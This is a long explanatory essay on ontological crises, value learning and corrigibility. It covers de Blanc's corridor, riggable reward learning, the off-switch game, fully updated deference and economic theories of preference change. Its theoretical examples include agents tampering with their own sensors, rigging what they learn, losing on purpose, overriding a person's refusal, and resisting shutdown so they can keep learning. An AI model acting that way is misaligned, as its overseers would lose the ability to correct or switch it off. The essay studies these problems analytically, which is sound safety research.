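*Ontology identification* considers an agent that is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and allow the agent to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest hypothesis left is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would then try to maximise the diamond in the universe outside the computer, and it is not obvious what actions it would take.

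Letting the agent believe in quantum physics does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose its utility function gives the same default value, c, to every state of the new model. If p is the remaining probability that the old model is right, whatever the agent does, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = p × EU_old(a) + (1 − p) × c.

The last term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses whatever would be best if the old model were true, even if p is one in a billion. Its utility function is unchanged by the discovery and its beliefs are accurate, but it acts on a model that it is almost certain is false.

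### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal. The old utility function U takes a state of the old model and returns a number. If a map φ (the Greek letter phi) takes each new state to an old one, the agent can apply φ first and then U. The combination, written U∘φ, is a utility function over the new states. De Blanc let φ be stochastic, so that it can spread a new state over several old ones with different probabilities. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states t:

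(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(t|s) U(t).

The remaining problem is to choose φ. De Blanc worked with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. He wanted φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match the models exactly if they had the same structure, and almost exactly if their structures were nearly the same.

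To make this precise, De Blanc added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though it need not be a true inverse of φ. He then measured how well each model could simulate the other. Given a state of the new model and an action, the new model predicts the next state directly. The agent can also translate the state into the old model with φ, predict the effect of the action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The closer the two predictions are, the better the maps. He applied the same test in the other direction and also required translated states to predict the right signals.

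He measured closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how badly a probability distribution Q approximates a true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If P makes an outcome certain and Q gives it a probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 0.15 bits. It is 1 bit if Q gives the outcome a probability of 0.5, and infinite if Q rules the outcome out. De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes that reduced the total divergence, a method called hill climbing.

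### Four locations become five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, but stays in place if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

In the best map from ten runs, each end of the new corridor translates to the same end of the old one, the second location to the second, and the fourth to the third. The middle location has no obvious counterpart, so φ splits it between the old second location, with probability 0.503, and the old third, with probability 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. The agent should therefore walk to the right end, which is also the intuitive answer. De Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, one might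 tell the agent to stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it thought.

The translation loses most at the middle location of the new corridor. A step to the right from there certainly leads to the fourth location, but translating through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36 and gives the right end nearly half. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends and roughly true of the two inner locations of the old corridor, which are recovered about 85 per cent of the time, but the middle location of the new corridor is recovered only 28 per cent of the time.

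De Blanc called the method ad hoc, defined it only for small finite models of this kind, and said that large models would need too much computation. Both models must have the same sensors and the same available actions. His program also found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change can improve. An agent that started its search somewhere else might settle on a different optimum and end up with a different goal.

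### Whether the translation keeps the goal

The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it is there. Suppose instead that its goal had been to stand in the third of the four locations. In the old model, that location was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, two steps from the left end is the third location, but one step from the right end is the fourth. An agent standing in the third location should therefore stay there if its goal is translated using the distance from the left end, but step right if it is translated using the distance from the right end.

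De Blanc's map gives the five locations utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so it favours stepping right. This is probably because his criterion compares predictions one action at a time. One step right from the old third location led to the right end, and among the three inner locations in the new corridor, this is true only of the fourth. But two steps left from the old third location led to the left end, which is true of the new third location and false of the fourth. The criterion does not test two steps together. A different but equally reasonable criterion might have favoured staying.

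For some goals, one translation seems correct and the other a mistake. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. They could conclude that heat does not exist and that they have nothing left to value. The article recommends instead that when one thing turns out to consist of another, people should by default value the second as they valued the first. But it accepts that an agent that no longer valued warmth at all would be just as consistent as one that valued kinetic energy.

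*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the idea of a correct translation some mathematical support. In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. The two parts could be, for example, well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, a property known in the paper as redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal nothing more about the other, a property called mediation. If Alice's variable has both properties and Bob's has mediation, then Alice's variable is a function of Bob's.

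Bob's variable must contain the temperature because each chunk reveals it, so it is part of what the chunks have in common. The converse also holds. Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his variable, so Alice can be sure that his variable contains hers only if each chunk alone determines hers. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

Temperature should therefore survive the move to quantum physics in de Blanc's example, at least approximately, even if the new model never mentions atoms. The theorem does not help with the corridor, because the two models give different numbers of steps from one end to the other. Concepts with both properties do not always exist, and even when they do, the agent still has to work out which part of its new model corresponds to which old concept. More generally, agents tend to replace a model because some of its predictions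 were wrong, and the theorem guarantees nothing about cases where the old and new models make different predictions.

A second view is that several translations can be equally faithful, and the old goal does not determine which to use. For the diamond agent, the obvious translation of "carbon atom" is "nucleus with six protons", a kind of redefinition that *Ontology identification* calls utility rebinding. But an agent that knows about neutrons will find that some of these nuclei have two more neutrons than usual. These are carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The old goal does not specify whether carbon-14 counts towards the total amount of diamond, because the question had never come up. The article compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities of human beings.

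Similarly, the people who valued warmth might have counted both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers as warmth. After learning that these are physically different, they could value both or decide that they cared about only one.

A third view is that the goal was always about something outside the model. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, attributes a version of this view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants the agent to keep optimising for the same external facts while its representation of them changes. Suppose the programmer chose the third location because it has a power socket. The right translation is then wherever the socket is, regardless of how well the maps simulate each other. If the agent knows about the socket and wants power, its preference for the third location was derived from that want, which the discovery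 doesn't change. If only the programmer knows, the agent will have to ask. *Ontology identification* points out that even asking may fail if the agent's goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms and its new model has no carbon atoms.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) draws a related distinction between the form of a goal and its meaning, and discusses changes of form that leave the best behaviour the same. In 1999, Ng and colleagues showed that a programmer can safely add extra rewards if they are differences of potentials, meaning roughly that each step earns the change in some score attached to the agent's state. Other researchers have studied simplified world models that are inaccurate but still lead to effective plans. This work suggests testing a translation by checking whether the same behaviour is still best. The test works well when the new model is a convenient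 simplification, but in the corridor it is circular, because the dispute is about which behaviour is best under the old goal when there are five locations.

The view that the goal was about something outside the model seems right whenever some fact about the agent or its makers determines what the goal referred to. If the programmer picked the third location on a whim, no such fact exists, and the two translations are equally good. The agent then has to adopt a more specific goal than the one it had. The discovery gives it a reason, based on its old goal, to prefer the third and fourth locations to the other three, so to that extent the information acts as evidence. But the old goal gives it no reason to choose between those two. That choice depends on the translation criterion or the starting point of the search, so in this respect the discovery comes closer to acting as a cause.

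Pärnpuu argues that researchers have grouped several different problems under one name. Some are simple reductions, like that of heat to kinetic energy. In others, several different things can correspond to one old category, or the two models may be so different that neither translates into the other. He also discusses "warrantless goals", such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. This case differs from de Blanc's because the agent still understands what a sister is. Its utility function can still apply to the world and give every available outcome the same low score.

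### Goals about the agent's own inputs

An agent can avoid ontological crises altogether if its goal refers only to its inputs. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has such a goal. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs, and tries to maximise the values that arrive through a reward channel. As de Blanc notes, the set of possible input sequences stays the same when the agent replaces its model of the world, so a utility function over those sequences never needs translating.

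De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. A heating agent of this kind might aim to keep its thermometer at 20 degrees. Learning quantum physics would not change that goal, but the agent could achieve it by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold. Similarly, a version of AIXI that wanted to see pictures of diamonds could take control of its own webcam. Such an agent keeps its goal whatever it discovers about the world, because the goal concerns only the agent's own inputs.

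It is hard to give AIXI a goal about anything other than its inputs, because its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs and its designers can interpret only what those programs predict about its inputs. One program might model every atom in the universe, but there is no general method for finding the diamonds in that model. *Ontology identification* suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses that represent causes explicitly, so that its goal could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This could still fail if the best causal model of the world were a model of a computer running some other program.

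Developers who train an agent have a similar difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a training objective cannot depend directly on anything the developers cannot observe. In one of its examples, a person and an AI system both receive a drone's camera and laser-scanner feeds, but neither directly observes the real size and shape of the objects they show.

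A goal about sensor inputs still applies when the agent adopts a new theory, but it may not when someone replaces the sensors. If the agent got a new thermometer, for example, a goal about the old one's readings would also need translating. De Blanc assumed that the sensors stay the same and left open what to do when they are replaced.

### Outcomes the agent had never considered

Suppose the agent in the corridor finds a door at the right end with a fifth location behind it. The four old locations keep their utilities, so the agent only has to decide what the new one is worth. Decision theorists call this awareness growth. In de Blanc's version, the agent learns that it was wrong about the length of the corridor, and it can't tell which of the three inner locations is new. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent can't identify its old outcomes in the new model, whereas in the simplest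 kind of awareness growth it can.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, use the example of Columbus, who could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not discovering a new continent. In their theory, the utility function for the larger set of outcomes keeps the old utility of every old outcome. The old outcomes lose some probability to the new one but keep their proportions. If Columbus had given probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to reaching India, turning back and sinking, and now gives 0.2 to finding a continent, the other three fall to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The theory doesn't determine how probable the new outcome should be, and the old utilities don't determine how good it is. The agent may therefore gain a fundamental preference without losing any.

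*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher, Lascarides and colleagues, 2015), which shares its title with Strohmaier and Messerli's work, argues that discoveries can also revise old preferences. In its example, someone who would rather eat fish than soup has a delicious soup and learns that it contains turmeric, which she had never heard of. She now prefers soup with turmeric to fish, so she gives up her general preference for fish over soup.

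Karni and Vierø could reply that she still prefers fish to soup without turmeric, which was the only soup she had ever considered. On that description, her old ranking survives. The disagreement is about whether "soup" was a complete outcome in her old model or a category that turned out to have parts, like carbon. She also tasted the soup, so the example is not a case of information alone. A machine that only read the recipe would learn that soup with turmeric exists, but not how much to value it.

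Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, distinguish these two kinds of discovery. Awareness grows by expansion when an agent recognises a further value that a familiar property can take, such as a kind of tiredness that new parents had not known about. It grows by refinement when the agent recognises a new property that divides old outcomes into finer ones, as turmeric divides soups into those with it and those without. They argue that Paul's epistemic transformations are best understood as awareness growth, and that an agent can plan for such growth rationally by adding a catch-all outcome, "something I have not thought of", and giving it a value.

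To find that value, the agent should ask how a version of itself that was more aware, and otherwise at least as good a judge, would evaluate the outcome. If the agent thinks this future self is equally likely to value the outcome at 10 or at −4, the agent should value it at 3 now, assuming its probabilities for the outcomes will stay the same and it doesn't care which values it ends up with. Steele and Stefánsson admit that the principle may rarely apply, because the agent must be able to imagine the possible future evaluations. Karni and Vierø (2014) also assign a utility to consequences that the agent can't yet imagine and that may not exist.

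A catch-all would help an artificial agent that later found a door at the end of the corridor. It would help the diamond agent much less, because once that agent learned of nuclear physics, almost every outcome it considered possible would fall into the catch-all.

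## Agents that learn what to value

Value learners are uncertain about their whole utility function, not only about the value of one unfamiliar outcome. Dewey (2011) proposed such an agent in *Learning What to Value*. It starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each. It revises the probabilities as it observes the world, and chooses the action with the highest average score, weighting each candidate by its probability.

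Suppose a robot of this kind carries blood samples between hospital wards. It has two candidates, "speed" with a weight of 0.6 and "safety" with a weight of 0.4. A fast trip scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety, while a careful trip scores 4 on speed and 8 on safety. The weighted average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0 for the fast trip and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6 for the careful one, so the robot goes fast.

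Then a nurse remarks that the ward got rid of its last robot because it kept bumping into patients. Under the robot's rule for reading evidence, this remark is four times as likely if safety is the right function as it is if speed is. Multiplying 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 4 gives 0.6 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.27 for speed and 0.73 for safety. The careful trip now wins by 6.9 to 2.7. The nurse gave no order or reward, so the robot received only information. A much weaker hint would have been enough, because the fast trip wins only while the weight on speed is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

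The averages can be compared only if the two functions share a scale. If the designers had doubled every safety score, the careful trip would have had the higher average from the start, 8.8 to 6.0. What the nurse said could correct that choice of scale only if the designers had included other scales among the candidates.

### Whether the goal has changed

In one sense, the remark clearly changed the robot's goal, because the robot's working goal is the weighted function it is maximising. The remark raised the value of a point of safety from two thirds of a point of speed to 2.67 points. *value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong forum discussion, accordingly describes Dewey's agent as having "a mutable value system".

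*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar robot in the opposite way, as one that "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". If the robot sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that the person wants coffee and get better at pursuing the objective it already had. It should not start wanting coffee for itself.

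The hospital robot fits this description too. If a complete description of a world includes both what the robot does and which function is right, the nurse's remark changed the probabilities of worlds but not their utilities, as would happen with any fixed utility function. The robot's overall goal, to serve whichever function is right, did not change.

Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that one can model a value learner either as an agent with a probability distribution over values or as a series of agents, each using new information to determine the values of the next. Both models can describe the same machine. A patient who wants to know how fast the robot will take the next corner needs to know its working goal. The overall goal explains why the robot would return to weights of 0.6 and 0.4 if it learned that the nurse had made the story up. The nurse's remark acted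 as evidence, because the change it caused reverses once the robot learns the story was false.

### What has to stay fixed

This second description is true only while the prior (the weights the robot starts with) and the rule for reading evidence stay the same. If someone reverses the rule, so that the robot treats the nurse's remark as four times as likely under "speed", the weight on speed rises to 0.86 and the fast trip wins by 8.6 to 4.6. The robot then has a different working goal, even though the hospital and the remark are the same.

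The robot has access to the right function only through its prior and its rule, so what stays fixed is closer to "do whatever this prior and this rule lead to" than to "do what the hospital wants". Changing either one changes a fundamental preference, even if the comment in the code still reads "serve the right function". A programmer could make such a change directly, and learning could also make it if part of the rule keeps training, as with the mining program's ore recogniser. Designers can make the robot uncertain about the rule as well, but then a prior over rules and a further rule for revising that prior have to stay fixed instead.

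A prior can also permanently rule out some goals. If the designers never considered patients' comfort as a candidate, its probability starts at zero, and no evidence can raise it because updating only multiplies that zero.

The rule is hard to get right because it has to specify how a person's behaviour relates to their goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, assumes that the person acts more or less optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that the person is often still learning how to act. For example, a new nurse who takes the long corridor may not know about the short one, and a robot that assumes she is an expert will conclude that she prefers the long one.

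Even experts may not act as the method assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the situation as a game between a person, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which does not. Both receive the person's reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. In their example, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

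Suppose θ is 0.51. The person gets slightly more from making two paperclips (1.02) than from making one of each (1.00). But a robot that considers every value of θ equally likely, and assumes the person is acting as if alone, would take two paperclips to mean that θ is above one half. Its average estimate would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot infers that θ is one half and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to the person, 4.1 more than the 90 paperclips.

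*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the same kind of game, in which both players know the robot's prior. The person can therefore work out what the robot believes and choose an action partly for its effect on that belief. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution might have the person transmit the parameters of the reward function at the start. The robot would then know the function and could use ordinary reinforcement learning.

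The robot treats the paperclip-making demonstration as evidence about θ and does not copy it. A value learner can treat an order the same way, so reading a report that a nurse had said "slow down" could shift its weights as much as hearing her say it.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a working assistant of this kind, which helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing beforehand what the structure is. People judged it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

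### When the agent can choose what it learns

The nurse's story about the last robot is true or false regardless of what the present robot does. But suppose the robot took its goal from whichever nurse it asked first, and knew that one would say "speed" and another "safety". It could then choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out how these two kinds of learning differ. Their agent learns from its observations which "reward function" to use. Each reward function scores a complete history of actions and observations, so it serves as a utility function.

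In the running example, a child chooses a career by asking a parent. The mother or the father answers "banker" or "doctor", and the first answer is final. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child scores 10 if it ends up with the banker's reward function and 1 if it ends up with the doctor's.

A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R|h) after each complete history h. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how probable each function is, and the agent only has to find out which environment it is in:

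P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) P(μ|h).

The sum runs over the possible environments μ, and the agent gets P(μ|h) by conditioning its prior on h. Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, and thinks "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. Asking either parent then reveals which of two worlds the child is in, so it makes no difference which parent the child asks.

Being unriggable is a weaker condition. Write e(h) for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after the history h. A process is unriggable if the expected average,

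Σ P(h|π) e(h),

is the same for every policy π that the agent might follow, both at the outset and from any later point. The agent then cannot push what it learns in a chosen direction on average. If some policy would change the sum, the process is riggable.

Suppose the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent then has an even chance of saying "banker", so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that the banker's function is right if it asks the mother, and that the doctor's is right if it asks the father. Both cannot be right, so no fact about that world fixes the function independently of whom the child asks.

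If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse is nearly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a large enough set of environments, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. The counterpart can look strange. In the example of the child whose parents' answers have four equally likely combinations, the correct reward function when both parents would say "banker" would be one and a half times the banker's function minus half the doctor's.

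An unriggable process can also let the agent completely reverse what it learns. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then tries to lose.

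### Acting against every candidate

An agent steers its own learning because of the way it scores its options. Like Dewey's agent, it judges each possible future by the weights it would have in that future. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ P(h|π) Σ P(R|h) R(h),

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over reward functions. The agent's actions affect both how well it does on a function, R(h), and how probable that function becomes, P(R|h). With a riggable process, it can raise the total by making an easy function more probable. Armstrong called this problem motivated value selection in his earlier paper.

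The result can be worse than a preference for easy goals. Suppose the banker's reward function gives the child 9 points for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, while the doctor's gives 0 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. Both functions favour asking the father, but the child asks the mother because it compares the 9 it would get by asking her and becoming a banker with the 1 it would get by asking the father and becoming a doctor.

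Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does it when following its best policy. Any riggable process would lead to it under some relabelling of its reward functions. Relabelling roughly means replacing the functions while keeping the structure of the learning.

The second description of the hospital robot, on which its overall goal never changed, does not usefully apply to the child with the riggable process. The child does have a fixed utility function in a sense. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the inner sum in the formula is itself a reward function over histories, and no observation changes it. But that function rewards the child for finishing with a goal on which it has scored well. It does not express the goal of serving whichever reward function is right, because the parents' conflicting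 answers do not reflect any fact about which one is right.

A builder can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying it to what the agent would have learned under a default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent that must maximise the function someone wrote an hour ago cannot influence it, but an agent that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. Forging a message no longer helps if the agent must instead maximise whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

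The researchers tested this remedy in a small simulated grid of twelve squares. The agent starts with money (the banker's reward, worth 10) to its north and a stethoscope (the doctor's reward, worth 1) to its south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The researchers used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran it 1,000 times for each set-up. One agent took its goal from the first parent it asked. The other, the counterfactual agent, took its goal from what the mother would have said if it had walked straight to her.

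When both agents knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary agent first walked to the mother to ask her, although it already knew her answer, and scored 9.5. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking either of them.

When all four combinations were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It scored 5.2 on average by its own measure, against 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. But the ordinary agent scored only 2.45 when judged by what the mother would have said, which the researchers treated as correct. When the parents always agreed, both agents learned to ask the father and scored 5.2.

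These results depend on the decision to treat the mother as the authority, which the agents could not have discovered. Designers have to make such decisions before the agent starts learning. Armstrong and colleagues accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to keep correcting an agent's idea of its goal therefore give it a reason to influence their corrections.

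Another difficulty is that an agent may change what the person it serves wants. The algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allow preferences to differ from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. The paper proves that without this restriction there are fundamental limits to learning how to assist. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses the more basic question of what an assistant should maximise when its influence changes a person's preferences, perhaps legitimately. If an assistant helps someone learn to love opera, it is not obvious whether to judge it by the person's old preferences or the new ones.

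### When the evidence runs out

Value learners are appealing partly because uncertainty may make them willing to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve in the 60 per cent of cases where she would like the hotel, and the booking is worth an average of 30 in those cases. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

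The benefit of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is therefore slightly better, but only if Alice's answer is reliable. Neth supposes that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. The value of asking then falls to 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

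At 2 per cent, Rob would still book the hotel after hearing Alice refuse. There would still be about a 16 per cent chance that she would like it, which gives booking an expected value of about 2.8. Rob would not avoid learning her answer, but deferring would also require Rob to follow it. Neth concludes that whether Rob defers depends on its prior. This removes much of the approach's appeal, since the original hope was that people would not have to specify their preferences correctly in advance.

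Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI system will eventually stop deferring to people even if their signals are reliable. Suppose the system has three candidate utility functions. It acts on the first, sees its programmers move towards the off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong. The other two are equally probable, and the best compromise between them would score 40 out of 100 on either. The programmers know which one is right and would score 60 on it without the system's help. If these were the only options, the system should let them switch it off.

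But it could also stay on, study the programmers until it knows which function is right, and then achieve, say, 90. That beats 60. An agent that expects to reach this point later has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Nor does the agent need to become certain. Once it expects no more useful evidence, it averages over whatever uncertainty remains and maximises

Σ P(i) U(i),

where P(i) is the final probability of candidate i and U(i) is that candidate's utility function. This sum no longer changes, so the value learner has become an agent with a fixed utility function, and further information can change only its plans. By default, it would also resist any attempt to edit its prior or its rule for reading evidence.

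One could try to prevent this by making the agent believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people. Arbital argues that this would also remove the agent's reason to defer to them. The agent defers because it believes people act on the right function, and if they do, it can learn that function from their behaviour.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies a simplified version of this timeline. The agent can learn nothing about the reward function until a set time, when it learns the function exactly and starts following the best policy for it. The model assumes that this function is the true one, in which case following it is harmless. Arbital's concern is an agent whose prior and rule lead it to a wrong function.

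Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that an agent would become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior had ruled out the right one. With a broad prior, it would remain cautious, ask permission and keep observing. If the prior left out the right function but included one that gave people at least 99.9 per cent of what they wanted, people would probably still do far better than on their own.

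Yudkowsky answered that the danger does not depend on certainty. The agent stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expects that, under any rule anyone now knows how to write, the average of its remaining candidate goals will be far from what people value. Russell also questioned the option of staying on and observing. If observing might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line, the agent should ask about that too.

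According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. A defender of value learning can accept that deference eventually ends and deny that this is a problem. If the agent's prior includes the right function and its rule for interpreting people is correct, it may be right to refuse to be switched off. But people want an off switch mainly in case they got the prior or the rule wrong, and in that case the agent's uncertainty does not protect them. Arbital's argument therefore seems to be a sound criticism of relying on uncertainty as a safeguard, though it doesn't show that value learning must go wrong.

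Some recent theoretical work concerns other safeguards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise work competently. As its title indicates, it treats uncertainty as only one requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment in a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut down, cause a catastrophe, or permanently replace its rewards with a high constant.

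The paper proposes separate values in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety values have ruled out unacceptable actions. These priorities would not weaken as the agent learned more about what people want, because they would not depend on its uncertainty.

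## How to tell a changed goal from a changed belief

An observer who wants to know whether news has changed an agent's goal usually has only the agent's choices to go on, and different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same choices. Suppose a program bets coins on tomorrow's weather. It reads an article about rain, and from then on it bets as if rain were three times as likely as dry weather. Perhaps it now thinks the chance of rain is 0.75 and values a coin equally in any weather. A bet that pays x coins if it rains and y coins if it stays dry then has an expected utility of

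0.75x + 0.25y.

Or perhaps it still thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, but now values a coin won in the rain three times as much as a coin won on a dry day. The expected utility of the same bet is then

0.5 × 3x + 0.5 × y = 1.5x + 0.5y.

This is exactly twice the first sum for any x and y, so a program that expects rain and a program that places extra value on coins received on rainy days will rank all such bets in the same order. The article changed a belief in one case and a utility in the other, but we can't tell which from a record of the bets.

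Savage's theory avoids the problem by assuming that the utility of a consequence does not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. That rules out valuing coins more on rainy days, but nobody could have learned from the bets that the assumption holds for the program. Jeffrey's theory drops the assumption. Bradley (2007) notes in *The kinematics of belief and desire* that an agent's preferences then do not generally determine its probabilities, though they do if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be for the agent.

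The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that preferences are only patterns of choice, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not adopted this view. If he was right, there is nothing more to find out about the two programs as long as they only bet. But they would behave differently if they could do more than bet. Suppose each holds ten coins whatever the weather and can pay one to seed the clouds and make rain more likely. The program that values rainy-day coins more has a reason to pay if the seeding works well enough, while the program that expects rain does not.

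A wider range of choices helps here because both programs choose whatever is best according to their own goals and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption too. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Any behaviour fits a perfect planner with a reward function that favours exactly that behaviour. It also fits a planner that always picks the worst option, with the sign of that reward function reversed, and a planner that ignores its reward function and just produces the behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that these absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. An observer therefore has to assume something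 about how the agent plans. This may be easy for a program with readable code, because its builders wrote the planner.

### Explaining every change with the same tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977) argue in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that an economist who sees behaviour change should assume constant tastes and keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden prices such as the time and skill it takes to enjoy something.

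One of their examples comes from Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds a skill. If an hour of music once gave a listener one unit of "music appreciation" and now gives two, each unit takes half as much time, so the listener consumes more units. The listener still values each unit as much as before.

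Under this explanation, the listener may not have learned any fact about music or come to want anything new, a possibility that the rain bets leave out. Similarly, a warehouse robot that starts choosing to stack crates rather than sweep may just have become better at stacking.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They claim that no other approach is as general. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that a theory in which tastes can change is usually more general, since it includes stable tastes as a special case. Assuming stable tastes makes a theory simpler, but each hidden skill or commodity that an economist adds to preserve that assumption makes it less simple. The method is valuable for finding overlooked explanations, but it can't test for changed goals because its result is the same for every agent.

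### Three models of what changes

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Bradley discusses the economists' thesis and compares three accounts of how preferences change. The accounts differ in whether they allow changes in an agent's information, prior beliefs, and fundamental desires.

An example adapted from his earlier paper shows how they work. A shopping program is buying a bottle of wine for its owner to take to a dinner. It gives white wine a value of 10 with fish and 3 with meat, and red wine a value of 4 with fish and 9 with meat. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to fish and 0.6 to meat, so white is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 and red is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7. It therefore plans to buy red.

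In the classical conditioning model, which the mining program followed after its survey, only the agent's information changes. When the host confirms that dinner will be fish, the program switches to white, now worth 10 against 4. The model works when the agent becomes certain of something that sums up all it has learned. It cannot explain how an agent responds to evidence that leaves it unsure, such as a call on a bad line in which the host probably said "fish".

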